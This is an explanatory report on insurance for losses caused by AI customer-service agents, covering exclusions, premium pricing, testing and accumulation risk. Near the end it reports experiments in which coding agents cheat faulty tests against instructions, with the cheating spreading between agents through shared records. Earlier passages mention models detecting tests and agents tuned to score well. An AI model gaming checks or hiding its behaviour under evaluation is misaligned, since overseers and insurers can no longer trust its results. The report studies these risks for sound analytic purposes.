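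Coverage B excludes defamation that the insured commits or directs "with knowledge of its falsity". The retailer therefore keeps its cover against the repair shop's claim if nobody at the retailer knew that the accusation was false. Recklessness doesn't trigger this exclusion, although it is enough for a public figure to prove actual malice. A claimant like Robby Starbuck could therefore win against an insured company by proving that it was reckless, and the exclusion wouldn't stop the insurer from paying.

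A complaint makes the retailer's position worse. Once the repair shop's lawyer has written to the retailer, someone there may know the accusation is false, and an insurer could treat the agent's next repetition as a knowing one. The standard form also excludes material the insured first published before the policy began, so a policy that starts in January may not cover an accusation the agent was already repeating in December.

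E&O, media and D&O policies usually exclude fraud and dishonesty. Many of these exclusions apply only after a final judgment has established the fraud, so the insurer pays for the defence until then. Many also count only the conduct of listed people against the company, often senior officers such as the chief executive and the finance chief. These lists don't include AI agents, but if a policy excludes "any fraudulent act" without specifying whose, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applies to the agent's behaviour.

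This wording would matter a lot under Rhode Island's H 5224, which lets a court presume that the agent had the state of mind needed for deceit and then hold the developer strictly liable. That liability doesn't depend on the developer's own state of mind, so a fraud exclusion limited to senior officers shouldn't apply. But if courts treated the agent's apparent knowledge as the company's, the company might lose its cover even if no human there knew about the lie.

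### Wilful acts in California

California law limits coverage regardless of the policy's terms. Under section 533 of the state's Insurance Code, an insurer isn't liable for a loss caused by the insured's "wilful act", but the insured's negligence doesn't excuse the insurer from paying. In *Shell Oil v. Winterthur* (1993), a state appeal court defined a wilful act as one done to cause damage, or done with knowledge that damage is highly probable or substantially certain.

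Section 533 would clearly apply to a retailer that instructed its agent to promise every customer a free repair, but not to one that merely rewarded closed tickets, unless that retailer knew what the agent was telling people. The published 4% rate is harder to classify, because at that rate some customer is almost certain to suffer a loss, though any particular customer is unlikely to. The supermarket comparison suggests that the policy should still pay, but an insurer could point to a cheap safeguard that the retailer had rejected.

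A neighbouring provision, section 533.5, bars insurers from paying fines, penalties or restitution when the state attorney general or a local prosecutor sues under California's unfair competition or false advertising laws. It applies regardless of intent, so a retailer that broke one of these laws without meaning to mislead anyone could have to pay the whole amount itself.

### When the stronger claim is worth less

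Proof that a company knew about the false answers helps the victim establish deceit, but it can also cause the company to lose its insurance cover. Fenwick calls the wider problem "classification risk", because cover may depend on how the claimant's lawyer describes the claim.

Suppose 1,000 customers who each lost $900 sue the retailer together. The retailer has $100,000 and an E&O policy that pays up to $1 million for careless mistakes but nothing for fraud. An executive's email suggests that he knew about the false answers, so the customers have a 60% chance of proving deceit. They have a 50% chance of winning a negligence claim, because the state's courts may allow negligent misrepresentation claims only over business guidance.

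Each claim is for $900,000. But if the customers prove deceit, they can collect only the retailer's $100,000, so that claim is worth $60,000 on average, while the negligence claim is worth $450,000. Their lawyer therefore has good reason to leave the email out of the case. If the retailer were rich enough to pay the judgment itself, the lawyer would probably emphasise the email, since fraud can bring punitive damages.

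The customers can allege both. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* explains that if a policy potentially covers any claim in a lawsuit, the insurer must generally defend the entire suit. The insurer then pays for the retailer's lawyers, but whether it pays the customers still depends on the final judgment. This creates a conflict of interest, because if the retailer is going to lose, the insurer would prefer a loss for fraud. California law can require the insurer to pay for an independent lawyer in that situation.

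The Meta decision threatens this arrangement. If a judge can treat negligence claims as claims about deliberate design, customers can't preserve the retailer's coverage just by leaving fraud out of the complaint.

### Telling the insurer about the error rate

A retailer that has measured how often its agent makes false promises must decide what to tell an insurer before buying cover. In much of the United States, a business that answers the application truthfully needn't volunteer more, provided it doesn't conceal something in bad faith. If the form asks about known faults in customer-facing software, the retailer must report the 4% rate. A false answer may let the insurer void the policy from the start, even if the claim is unrelated to warranties.

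California goes further by requiring each side to disclose the material facts it knows if the other side can't discover them. An insurer can cancel the policy even when the concealment was unintentional. A private test result of 40 false promises in 1,000 answers could plausibly be such a fact.

Under the United Kingdom's Insurance Act 2015, a business must disclose every material circumstance known to its senior managers or the people who arrange its insurance, or at least enough to prompt the insurer to ask. It must also disclose what a reasonable search of its information would have revealed. Information held by the AI agent isn't automatically treated as known to those people, but a search could include the agent's chat logs. A retailer that never looked at the logs could have breached this duty even if it didn't know the agent's error rate.

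If the breach was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can cancel the policy and keep the premium. If it was careless or innocent and the insurer would only have charged more, the insurer reduces the payment in proportion. For example, if a retailer paid £20,000 for a policy that would have cost £30,000 had the insurer known the error rate, the insurer pays two-thirds of each claim, or £60,000 on a £90,000 claim.

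Some insurers now require policyholders to disclose how they use and control AI. Ropes & Gray points out that these disclosures can determine whether the policy pays, not just what it costs. Many E&O policies exclude claims over mistakes that the policyholder knew, before its cover began, might lead to a claim, so a retailer with fifty complaints should report them under its old policy before switching insurers.

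A retailer that reports a 4% error rate to its insurer also creates evidence that it knew about the errors, and customers may be able to obtain that evidence. The insurer could still argue later that the harm was expected. The retailer can reduce that risk by asking for a written term saying that a disclosed error rate doesn't, by itself, make an injury expected.

### The ISO exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard policy forms that many American insurers rely on. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add three ISO exclusions for generative AI to liability policies. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reprints them.

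| Form | What it removes | Effect on the retailer's claims |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Removes cover for the scald and the defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | Removes cover for the defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work | Removes cover for the scald if the retailer relies on that separate cover |

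All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can "create content or responses". The retailer's agent clearly meets this definition. The definition has no exception for accidents, so cover is the same whether the harm came from a random error or a habit rewarded in training, and nobody has to work out what information the agent had.

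None of the three affects the $900, because the CGL policy never covered it. The exclusions that affect the misled customer are in other policies.

### Berkley's broader exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley has introduced an AI exclusion it calls "absolute" for D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability policies. It removes cover for any claim that stems from the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes wording that extends this to use "by any person or entity". The exclusion also applies to statements about AI and alleged breaches of AI laws, so it could remove cover for both the investors' claim over exaggerated accuracy and the customer's claim over her warranty.

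Berkley's definition includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, not just generative AI. Policyholder Pulse observes that, read literally, this would include tools companies used for years before chatbots became common. The law firm Lathrop GPM reports that absolute exclusions of this kind can expressly list statements by chatbots and virtual agents. An E&O policy with such a term would almost certainly not pay the $900.

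Hamilton Insurance Group has excluded claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI. This version is limited to generative AI, but it requires even less connection between the AI and the claim. A retailer whose E&O policy contains either version would probably need affirmative AI cover, which expressly insures against losses caused by AI.

### How far "arising out of" reaches

Courts often read "arising out of" to require only some causal connection. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the CG 40 47 exclusion may apply when AI is one of several contributing factors. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives an insurance researcher's example of a builder who uses AI for a single estimate and nothing else on the job. If that estimate contributes to a later injury, the exclusion could apply.

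Policyholders have long replied that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts against the insurer. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed down the trigger of his pistol so that it fired too easily. While he was hunting, he drove over rough ground, and the gun went off and injured a passenger. His homeowner's policy excluded injuries arising out of the use of a vehicle. California's Supreme Court held that the policy covered him because filing the trigger was a careless act unrelated to driving.

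That reasoning could help the retailer if the lock meant to keep the washing machine's filter shut was also faulty, because the lock would be a separate cause with no connection to AI. If only the agent's advice was wrong, a narrow reading wouldn't help, because the harm came directly from the agent's answer.

Courts also resist exclusions that remove nearly everything a policy promises. Policyholder Pulse argues that as AI spreads through ordinary business, almost any claim could involve it, so reading an AI exclusion literally would leave some companies with no real cover. The argument is weak for the retailer's CGL policy, which would still pay if a customer slipped in the shop. It is much stronger for a company that sells only an AI agent and bought an E&O policy with Berkley's exclusion.

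### How many policies contain these exclusions?

Nobody has published a reliable count of policies that exclude generative AI. Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, searched state filings up to July 31, 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force. Insurers started filing in August 2025, a month after ISO published the forms, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). The records are state-level filings, not policies as that title suggests, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states presumably adds 40 to the total.

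That article names W. R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG as having filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April. But filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, and Ropes & Gray note that several have publicly denied any current plan to use theirs. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, said he didn't yet know how many insurers were adopting them. The filings also leave out much of the surplus lines market, where insurers take on unusual risks and generally don't need state approval for their wording.

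The head of a company that planned to sell AI cover had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately. His company stood to gain if they did. Competition discourages insurers from adopting them, because a business that uses AI everywhere may prefer an insurer that doesn't exclude AI.

### What courts have decided

No published ruling appears to have applied any of the new AI exclusions as of early December 2026. Lyons still describes the disputes as "coming". The Meta case is the nearest guide, but it concerned the meaning of "accident" and involved no AI exclusion.

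The first disputes may concern older policies. CGL policies generally cover injuries that happen during the policy period, even if the victim sues years later, so a retailer whose 2025 policy had no AI exclusion may still be covered for a scald that year. Its lawyers could also use the new exclusion forms as evidence that the 2025 policy covered AI. PropertyCasualty360 concludes that adding an exclusion will generally reduce cover, because earlier policies didn't specifically exclude AI. If so, the retailer can argue that an insurer would hardly need to remove cover it had never given. The insurer would answer that it added the exclusion only to make its original intention clear.

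## How would an insurer price the risk?

A retailer whose ordinary policies exclude AI can look for affirmative AI cover. To price it, the insurer has to estimate how many customers the retailer's AI agent will mislead, how many of them will claim, and how much each claim will cost. Insurers price car and fire insurance using decades of claims data, but they have almost no such data for AI agents.

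### From false answers to a premium

The pure premium is the expected loss per policy, before the insurer adds expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty. It equals the expected number of claims (the frequency) multiplied by the average cost of a claim (the severity).

Suppose the retailer's agent handles one million conversations a year and gives a false assurance in 0.2% of them, for example by saying that a warranty covers an excluded repair. This rate is lower than the 4% in earlier examples because most conversations don't involve warranties. If 5% of the 2,000 misled customers claim, the insurer receives 100 claims. At $900 each, the pure premium is $90,000.

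The insurer also has to cover its expenses and make a profit. If these take 35% of the premium, the other 65% must cover the $90,000 in claims, so the premium is $90,000 ÷ 0.65, or about $138,000 (roughly 14 cents a conversation). Adding 35% to $90,000 would give $121,500, which is too little because expenses and profit are a share of the premium, not of the claims.

Changing the assumptions changes the premium a great deal.

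| Change | Claims a year | Expected cost | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $90,000 | $138,000 |
| False assurances in 0.04% of conversations | 20 | $18,000 | $28,000 |
| False assurances in 1% of conversations | 500 | $450,000 | $692,000 |
| Strict liability | 140 | $126,000 | $194,000 |
| Defence costs included | 100 | $180,000 | $277,000 |
| Strict liability and defence costs | 140 | $198,000 | $305,000 |

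The second and third rows show what happens if the false-assurance rate is five times lower or higher than the insurer's best guess. The premium has to reflect the average of the three rates, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the insurer gives the 0.2% rate a 50% chance and each of the others a 25% chance. The average is then 0.36%, because the higher rate would add much more to the losses than the lower rate would save. This raises the premium to about $249,000, even though the insurer's best guess is still 0.2%. A cautious insurer would add a further margin.

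The first row is based on a negligence rule, under which some misled customers would lose their cases and others wouldn't bother to claim. If the retailer had to pay for every false assurance that cost a customer money, perhaps 7% would claim successfully instead of 5%, which would raise the premium by 40%.

Liability insurers usually pay for legal defence as well as the claims themselves. Suppose each claim costs $300 to handle, and two claims a year go to court at $30,000 each. Defence then costs $90,000 a year, as much as the claims. Strict liability leaves less to argue about, so perhaps only one claim goes to court. Once the premium includes defence costs, strict liability raises it by only 10%.

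### Why past claims are a poor guide

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) points out that AI agents have no history of closed claims yet. Even when they do, many of the claims will concern models that nobody uses any more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Insurers usually start a new kind of cover with low limits and expand it as claims accumulate. Trout and colleagues expect this to fail for AI, because any pricing model built on past claims will lag behind the agents. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells an alternative, but the argument is sound for the false-assurance rate.

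Some parts of the calculation, such as the share of misled customers who complain and the price of a washing machine repair, don't depend much on which model gave the answer. An insurer could estimate these from old claims, including claims about human clerks.

An insurer can learn little from a small retailer's claims record, even if the retailer's agent never changes. Under the original assumptions, a retailer with 10,000 conversations a year would expect one claim a year and have a 37% chance of none. If its agent were five times safer, the chance of a claim-free year would be 82%. Claim-free years are likely enough in both cases that the insurer can't use one to tell the two rates apart.

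### What can replace past claims

Insurers adjust prices using rating factors, characteristics such as a driver's age that help predict losses. Each of the likely factors for an AI agent affects a different part of the price calculation.

| Rating factor | What it helps to estimate | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Deception tests | False-assurance rate | How often the agent says yes to excluded repairs |
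| Use | Number of chances to mislead | Conversations a month, by subject |
| Autonomy | How far an error spreads before anyone notices | Whether the agent only answers or also books the repair |
| Transaction limits | Cost of each claim | Staff must approve any promise above $300 |
| Human review | Share of errors that reach customers | Staff check answers that the agent marks as uncertain |
| Logs | Cost of investigating and defending claims | A record of the warranty text the agent retrieved |

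Trout and colleagues recommend using test scores as "quasi-actuarial" data, a partial substitute for claims records. The insurer would then adjust the price for the system's design, its safeguards and the industry that uses it, and add a charge for errors that could affect many policyholders at once.

Cowbell, an American insurer, warns against relying on general tests of the underlying model, which it says is like predicting a driver's accidents from a blueprint of the engine. It rates whether a company can see what its AI systems are doing, how reliably they work given the authority they have, and how well the company governs them. It also plans to collect data continuously from customers' systems. Cowbell has a product to sell, but safety tests support its warning, since changing only the instructions has cut one model's misbehaviour about thirtyfold.

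Other insurers ask for much less information. The chief executive of Testudo, a startup backed by insurers at the Lloyd's of London market, told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour from "high-level factors" about the model's provider, the application and the business. That leaves little time to test how a particular agent behaves, so two retailers that give the same model very different instructions could receive similar quotes.

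### Can an insurer trust the test?

Nobody can yet say how well test scores predict claims, because that requires comparing the scores with actual claims. But an insurer can work out the most a test could reveal.

Suppose the insurer runs the agent through 1,000 typical conversations and passes it only if it gives no false assurances. An agent that misleads 1% of customers would almost never pass, so if the agent passes, the insurer can rule that rate out. But an agent with a 0.2% rate has a 14% chance of passing, and one with a 0.04% rate has a 67% chance. The test can't reliably distinguish these two agents, even though their fair premiums differ by $110,000.

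A larger sample of real conversations gives a much better estimate. If the insurer checks 10,000 randomly chosen logs and finds 20 false assurances, the true rate is probably between 0.12% and 0.31%, which narrows the premium to between $83,000 and $215,000. Having staff check the logs at $4 a conversation would cost $40,000. Insurers will probably use another AI system for most of the checking, and will then have to estimate how many false assurances that system misses.

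Retailers also have a strong reason to tune their agents to the test. If an agent misleads 1% of customers but the test result is 0.04%, the retailer saves $664,000 a year in premium. The retailer could fine-tune the agent on questions from earlier tests, or use a stricter system prompt during the test. Even an honest retailer's agent may score too well, because recent models often detect when they are being tested. An insurer can make tuning harder by writing new questions based on the retailer's own warranties and by sampling logs from before the retailer applied for cover. It could also make cover conditional on the retailer using the prompt and model it submitted for testing.

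### Pricing an agent by what it does

Xu and colleagues propose to price agents from their traces, the logs of each action an agent takes during a task. They argue that a model has no single price, because the same model might be harmless when it looks up documents and ruinous when it moves money. The method, which they call trace-economic underwriting, prices each "episode", a combination of customer, task and trace. It has five steps:

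1. Score each action for how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it happened, and how easily someone could prove that it caused a loss. The first score multiplies the others, so merely reading a file adds no risk.
2. Combine the scores into a risk score *R*, which is 60% the average for all actions and 40% the average for the riskiest fifth.
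3. Convert *R* into a probability of loss, by default 1 / (1 + *e*^(3 − 6*R*)).
4. Estimate the insurer's expected payment *E*[*L*] from that probability and the likely size of the loss, allowing for the deductible, the limit and the difficulty of proving the cause.
5. Set the premium at (1 + *θ*)*E*[*L*] + *λ* × CVaR₉₅, where *θ* is a percentage added to the expected loss, CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and *λ* is how heavily the insurer charges for such losses.

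In one worked example, a coding agent repairs a program that reads dates and then changes a company's live database. Only two of its ten actions alter anything. The risk score is 0.29, which gives a 22.1% chance of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is about $18,327. The premium is the expected loss plus a 5% margin (*θ*), 30% of the worst-case average (*λ* = 0.3) and $50 for administration, which comes to $12,324. Few companies would pay 42% of the amount at stake to insure it. Under the method's default figures, an engineer could review the task beforehand for $80, and the score can also trigger that review.

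Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated episodes and on 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks. They had no insurance claims, so they invented plausible loss sizes and compared them with 31 public incidents, whose losses ranged from Air Canada's C$812 to the roughly $2.3 billion that a cyberattack cost a health payments company. All but one of 10,037 public cybersecurity incidents fitted their loss categories, but they did not use these incidents to estimate how often agents fail.

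In the simulation, charging every customer the same price missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per episode, and pricing by trace cut this error to $569. On the real traces, reviewing the 18.8% of tasks that the method selected reduced losses in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers did about as well but sent 51.3% of tasks for review. Accurate pricing without review did not change these losses.

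Even with better information, premiums covered claims and expenses in only 23.8% of simulated portfolios when *λ* was 0.3. Raising *λ* to 1 increased that to 79.8%, but the higher prices drove customers away.

The fall in pricing error is only limited evidence for the method. The simulation generated each trace from a hidden probability of failure and then used the same probability to calculate the expected loss, so the traces were certain to be informative about that loss. On the real coding tasks, the dollar losses came from the method's own scoring rules, not from customers' actual losses. A second expert accepted 295 of 300 suggested labels unchanged, which supports the rules' logic but can't confirm the dollar amounts.

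The best independent evidence is a test of whether the score could predict which of 5,000 coding tasks had failed. Given one failed and one successful task, the method rated the failed one as riskier 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 67.6% for a neural network trained on the traces. This accuracy is useful for deciding which tasks to review, but far from enough to set an exact premium.

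The method also fits the warranty case badly. It discounts losses from advice because they are harder to trace to the agent than losses from a deleted file. The agent's log ends with its answer and doesn't show whether the customer ordered the repair. In some customer-service tests, the relationship between the score and failure was even reversed, since an agent that takes few actions may have failed because its rules prevented it from helping. Xu and colleagues present their results as a comparison of pricing methods, not as rates an insurer could charge.

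### Policies on sale

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, examined 14 products that expressly cover some kind of AI loss and found that eight list hallucination. They relied mainly on what insurers say in public, so this is an upper limit on how many would actually pay. The main products for a company in the retailer's position are:

- Armilla, a Toronto company that sells cover on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, offers up to $25 million. Armilla AI (2026) lists financial loss from hallucinations and claims over misleading outputs, and says each policy includes an independent certification of the AI system.
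- AIUC offers up to $50 million, according to Leung and colleagues, and ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Auditors try to make the agent hallucinate, leak data or act dangerously, and the price reflects how safe it proves to be, Fortune (2025) reported.
- Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, backs a guarantee that a developer gives its customers about how well a model will perform.
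- HSB, a Munich Re company, has sold AI liability cover to small businesses since March 2026. It covers bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, according to AgentInsured (2026), a website that tracks this market.
- Testudo offers up to $9.25 million for claims over AI-generated output, including legal costs, according to Atrium, one of its backers.
- Cowbell will sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 1, 2027. It responds to an "AI Incident", which includes "inaccurate or unsafe outputs", according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

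Another startup, Harbor, raised $10 million in October 2026. Hinton reports that it plans to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk.

A policy sold as covering AI hallucinations may not pay for every false output. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Armilla's cover, which went on sale in 2025, included hallucinations, meaning "false or misleading AI outputs". But according to Armilla AI's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reposted Financial Times article, one false output wasn't enough for a payout. The insurer had to find that the system was performing worse than it did at first. For example, the policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. If a retailer's chatbot stayed at 95%, the policy wouldn't have covered errors in the other 5% of its answers.

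That trigger also rewarded tuning a model to the test, because an inflated first score could lower the premium and make any later fall look larger. Armilla's 2026 description lists hallucinations and inaccuracies separately from "measurable underperformance", which suggests that a single false answer may now be enough for a claim. A retailer should check the policy itself before relying on that reading.

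Cowbell's announcement also leaves it unclear whether its policy would cover the $900. The lawsuits it lists concern discrimination, intellectual property, bodily injury and property damage, not financial loss from a false statement. But *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one of Cowbell's examples, in which a bookkeeping agent files wrong tax returns and clients sue over the penalties, which are also a purely financial loss. The policy may also pay to correct false output and notify the people who received it, so some misled customers could learn of the error before they order a repair.

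These liability policies pay only what the retailer legally owes. If the law requires negligence for liability and the retailer was careful, they pay nothing. Armilla AI's *Armilla Launches Affirmative AI Liability Insurance with Lloyd's Underwriter, Chaucer* urges companies to buy cover to protect themselves "regardless of fault", but it does not promise to compensate customers.

Suppose the developer gives the retailer a performance guarantee that its agent will mislead no more than 0.2% of customers, and the rate turns out to be 1%. The developer owes the retailer the promised payment whether or not it was careless, and its insurer covers that payment. Misled customers benefit only if the retailer passes the money on.

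AIUC's position creates a conflict of interest. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* notes that the company writes the standard, accredits the auditors and prices the insurance, while a licensed insurer issues the policy and pays the claims. Insurers have written safety standards before, including for electrical equipment in the 1890s, and they had good reason to get them right because they paid for the fire damage. AIUC earns a commission on each policy, so it has less to lose from a lenient audit, at least until the insurers behind it notice the resulting claims.

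Published prices are scarce. AgentInsured gives a range of $15,000 to $45,000 a year for $5 million of cover, which it describes as a market observation. If 65% of a $30,000 premium is available for claims, it covers expected losses of $19,500, or about 22 claims of $900. That is enough for the retailer's agent only if its false-assurance rate is near the bottom of the earlier range, or if the policy requires the retailer to pay most small claims itself. Many businesses may not want to pay more than $30,000. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, over two-thirds of business leaders would pay at least 10% more in premiums for cover against generative AI risks. For a retailer that spends $100,000 a year on insurance, 10% is only $10,000.

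### Who buys the cover

Adverse selection occurs when the customers most likely to claim are also the most likely to buy. Suppose ten retailers apply for cover. Five have agents that mislead 0.04% of customers, and five have agents that mislead 1%. The fair premiums are $28,000 and $692,000, but the insurer can't tell the two groups apart, so it charges everyone the average, $360,000. The five lower-risk retailers expect losses of only $18,000 each and decline. The remaining five have expected claims of $450,000 each, so the insurer has to raise the price to $692,000. Xu and colleagues found the same spiral in their simulation when every customer paid one price.

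Insurance buyers can also be safer than average, because a cautious manager may both test the agent thoroughly and insist on insurance. Nobody has the claims data to show whether buyers of AI coverage are, on balance, safer or riskier.

Testing reduces adverse selection because a careful retailer can prove that it deserves a lower price. Insurers can also refuse the worst risks. An executive at Chaucer, one of the insurers behind Armilla's product, said it wouldn't cover systems it judged too prone to breaking down. But insurers may not be good at judging this yet. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five reported mature controls over autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so the gap is at most weak evidence that underwriters misjudge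 the risk.

A retailer can also change the risk after buying the policy, by switching models or by letting an agent that had only answered questions start approving refunds. Xu and colleagues recommend contract terms that require the insurer to reassess the price after a major model upgrade. The customer would also have to disclose what the agent does, how independently it acts and how much money it can commit.

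### Deductibles and sublimits

Insurance also creates moral hazard. Suppose the retailer could spend $20,000 a year to make its agent quote the relevant clause before answering, and this would halve the 100 claims and save $45,000. If the insurer pays every claim in full and the premium is fixed for the year, the retailer gets none of that saving.

A deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays itself, restores some of the incentive, but how much depends on its form. The retailer might pay the first $500 of each claim or the first $50,000 of claims each year. Either way, the retailer expects to pay $50,000 and the insurer expects to pay $40,000, so the premium is about $62,000. Quoting the clause saves the retailer $25,000 with the per-claim deductible, enough to justify spending the $20,000, but only $5,000 with the yearly one, because 50 claims would still use up most of it.

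A deductible on each claim also protects the insurer better than a yearly one if it has misjudged the false-assurance rate. If the rate is really 1%, the 500 claims cost $450,000. The insurer pays $200,000 of this with a $500 deductible on each claim, but $400,000 with the yearly deductible. If the insurer can verify the safeguard, it could instead offer a discount for it. The retailer would then have a reason to add the safeguard without having to pay so much of each loss.

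With the usual deductible of several thousand dollars per claim, though, the retailer would pay every $900 claim itself.

A sublimit caps what a policy pays for one kind of loss. A broker quoted in the Financial Times article said that a general technology policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities. That would cover 27 of the retailer's 100 expected claims in full. A cap this low protects the insurer from a risk it can't price and makes the policy less attractive to a retailer that knows its agent is bad. It also leaves a careful retailer with little protection in an unusually bad year.

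Xu and colleagues would use sublimits more selectively, for losses whose cause is hard to verify. By that reasoning, an insurer could offer a higher sublimit to a retailer that keeps complete logs, because the insurer could use them to check whether the agent gave each customer the false answer.

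## Can insurers bear losses that strike many customers at once?

An insurer can price every policy correctly and still run out of money if too many policyholders claim in the same year. Car crashes in different towns are mostly independent, so an insurer with enough drivers can predict its total claims fairly well. Failures of AI agents are less independent, because thousands of companies run their agents on a few developers' models. One bad update to a model could make all the agents running on it mislead customers in the same week. Insurers call the danger of one cause producing claims from many policyholders at once "accumulation risk."

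### Why more policies don't solve the problem

Suppose an insurer sells *n* similar policies. The yearly claims on each have a standard deviation of σ, a measure of how far they typically stray from their average. The claims on any two policies have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the average loss per policy (the square of its standard deviation) is:

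σ²(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ)

As the insurer sells more policies, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second grows towards ρ. If σ is $300,000, the standard deviation of the average loss is as follows.

| Number of policies | Unrelated claims (ρ = 0) | Correlated claims (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 100 | $30,000 | $166,000 |
| 10,000 | $3,000 | $164,000 |

The insurer needs capital, meaning money beyond its premiums, to pay claims in bad years. Suppose it holds capital equal to 2.6 standard deviations of the average loss per policy, which would be enough in about 199 years out of 200 if losses followed a bell curve. With 100 policies, it needs $78,000 of capital per policy if claims are unrelated and $432,000 if they are correlated. If its investors expect a 10% annual return on that capital, each retailer's premium rises by $7,800 if claims are unrelated and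 $43,200 if they are correlated. Selling 10,000 policies would cut the increase to $780 for unrelated claims but leave it at almost $43,000 for correlated ones.

Losses from a shared AI model probably don't follow a bell curve, though. In Xu and colleagues' model, most years are ordinary, but a common failure, such as a bad update to the AI model, occasionally hits every policyholder. Suppose the failure has a 5% chance of happening each year and raises the average retailer's claims from $90,000 to $900,000. The standard deviation of the average loss per policy then never falls below about $177,000, however many policies the insurer sells. An insurer with capital equal to 2.6 standard deviations would hold $459,000 per policy, but it would need about $770,000 per policy on top of its premiums to survive the bad year.

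This insurer has to collect $130,500 per policy to cover its expected claims, but in 19 years out of 20 it pays out only $90,000 per policy. A competitor that ignored the risk of a bad year could charge much less and look well run for a long time.

Expensive capital also leaves fewer risks worth insuring. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, every task was worth insuring when the insurer charged nothing extra for extreme losses, but only 51.5% were worth insuring at the highest charge tested. Reviewing or restricting risky actions beforehand raised that share to 67.5% in the simulation but made almost no difference on real coding tasks.

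### Can misbehaviour spread between agents?

Agents can also fail together by copying each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

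Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The experiments are good evidence that connected agents' failures are correlated, but they don't provide a value of ρ for retailers. The agents cheated an automated check, often by adapting code they could see had worked, and no customer relied on a false statement. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. The cheating could spread only because the agents shared a record, which competing retailers wouldn't normally do.

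A shared record is more plausible inside one retailer. If its agent reads old tickets to learn how to answer new ones, a ticket marked "resolved" after the agent falsely told a customer yes is much like an accepted cheat. The habit of giving false answers could spread between retailers if a software supplier let all its clients' agents learn from the same tickets.

Another of Vaid's results suggests that agents could fail together without any contact with each other. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when the instructions left that sentence out. A supplier that put a sentence with a similar effect in its standard prompt could give hundreds of retailers the same fault.

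Seeing an accepted cheat increased cheating in all five OpenAI models tested, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An insurer can therefore reduce its accumulation risk by covering retailers that use different developers' models. If it splits 100 policies equally among retailers using four developers' models, and claims are correlated at 0.3 within each group but unrelated between groups, the standard deviation falls from $166,000 to about $86,000. The real reduction is probably smaller, because retailers that use different models may all reward their agents for closing tickets.

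### Limits, reinsurance and mutuals

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that many policies limit what the insurer pays for a single underlying error, however many people sue. If a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits and the limit is $5 million, the insurer pays no more than $5 million. This limit protects the insurer against a very large loss at one retailer, but it doesn't help much if a faulty update costs 10,000 retailers $900,000 each, because every claim is within its limit and the total is $9 billion.

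The insurer could set a lower payout limit for failures of a shared model, but retailers would then lose most of their cover in the year they needed it most. It could also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. An insurer with 100 policies might pay the first $20 million of claims and have a reinsurer pay the next $70 million. This works well if the reinsurer's other policies cover unrelated risks such as earthquakes, but badly if it has sold the same cover to every other AI insurer.

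The insurance industry as a whole could pay $9 billion. Trout puts the surplus of American property and casualty insurers (their assets minus their liabilities) at about $1.1 trillion. The difficulty is spreading the loss widely enough that no single insurer fails.

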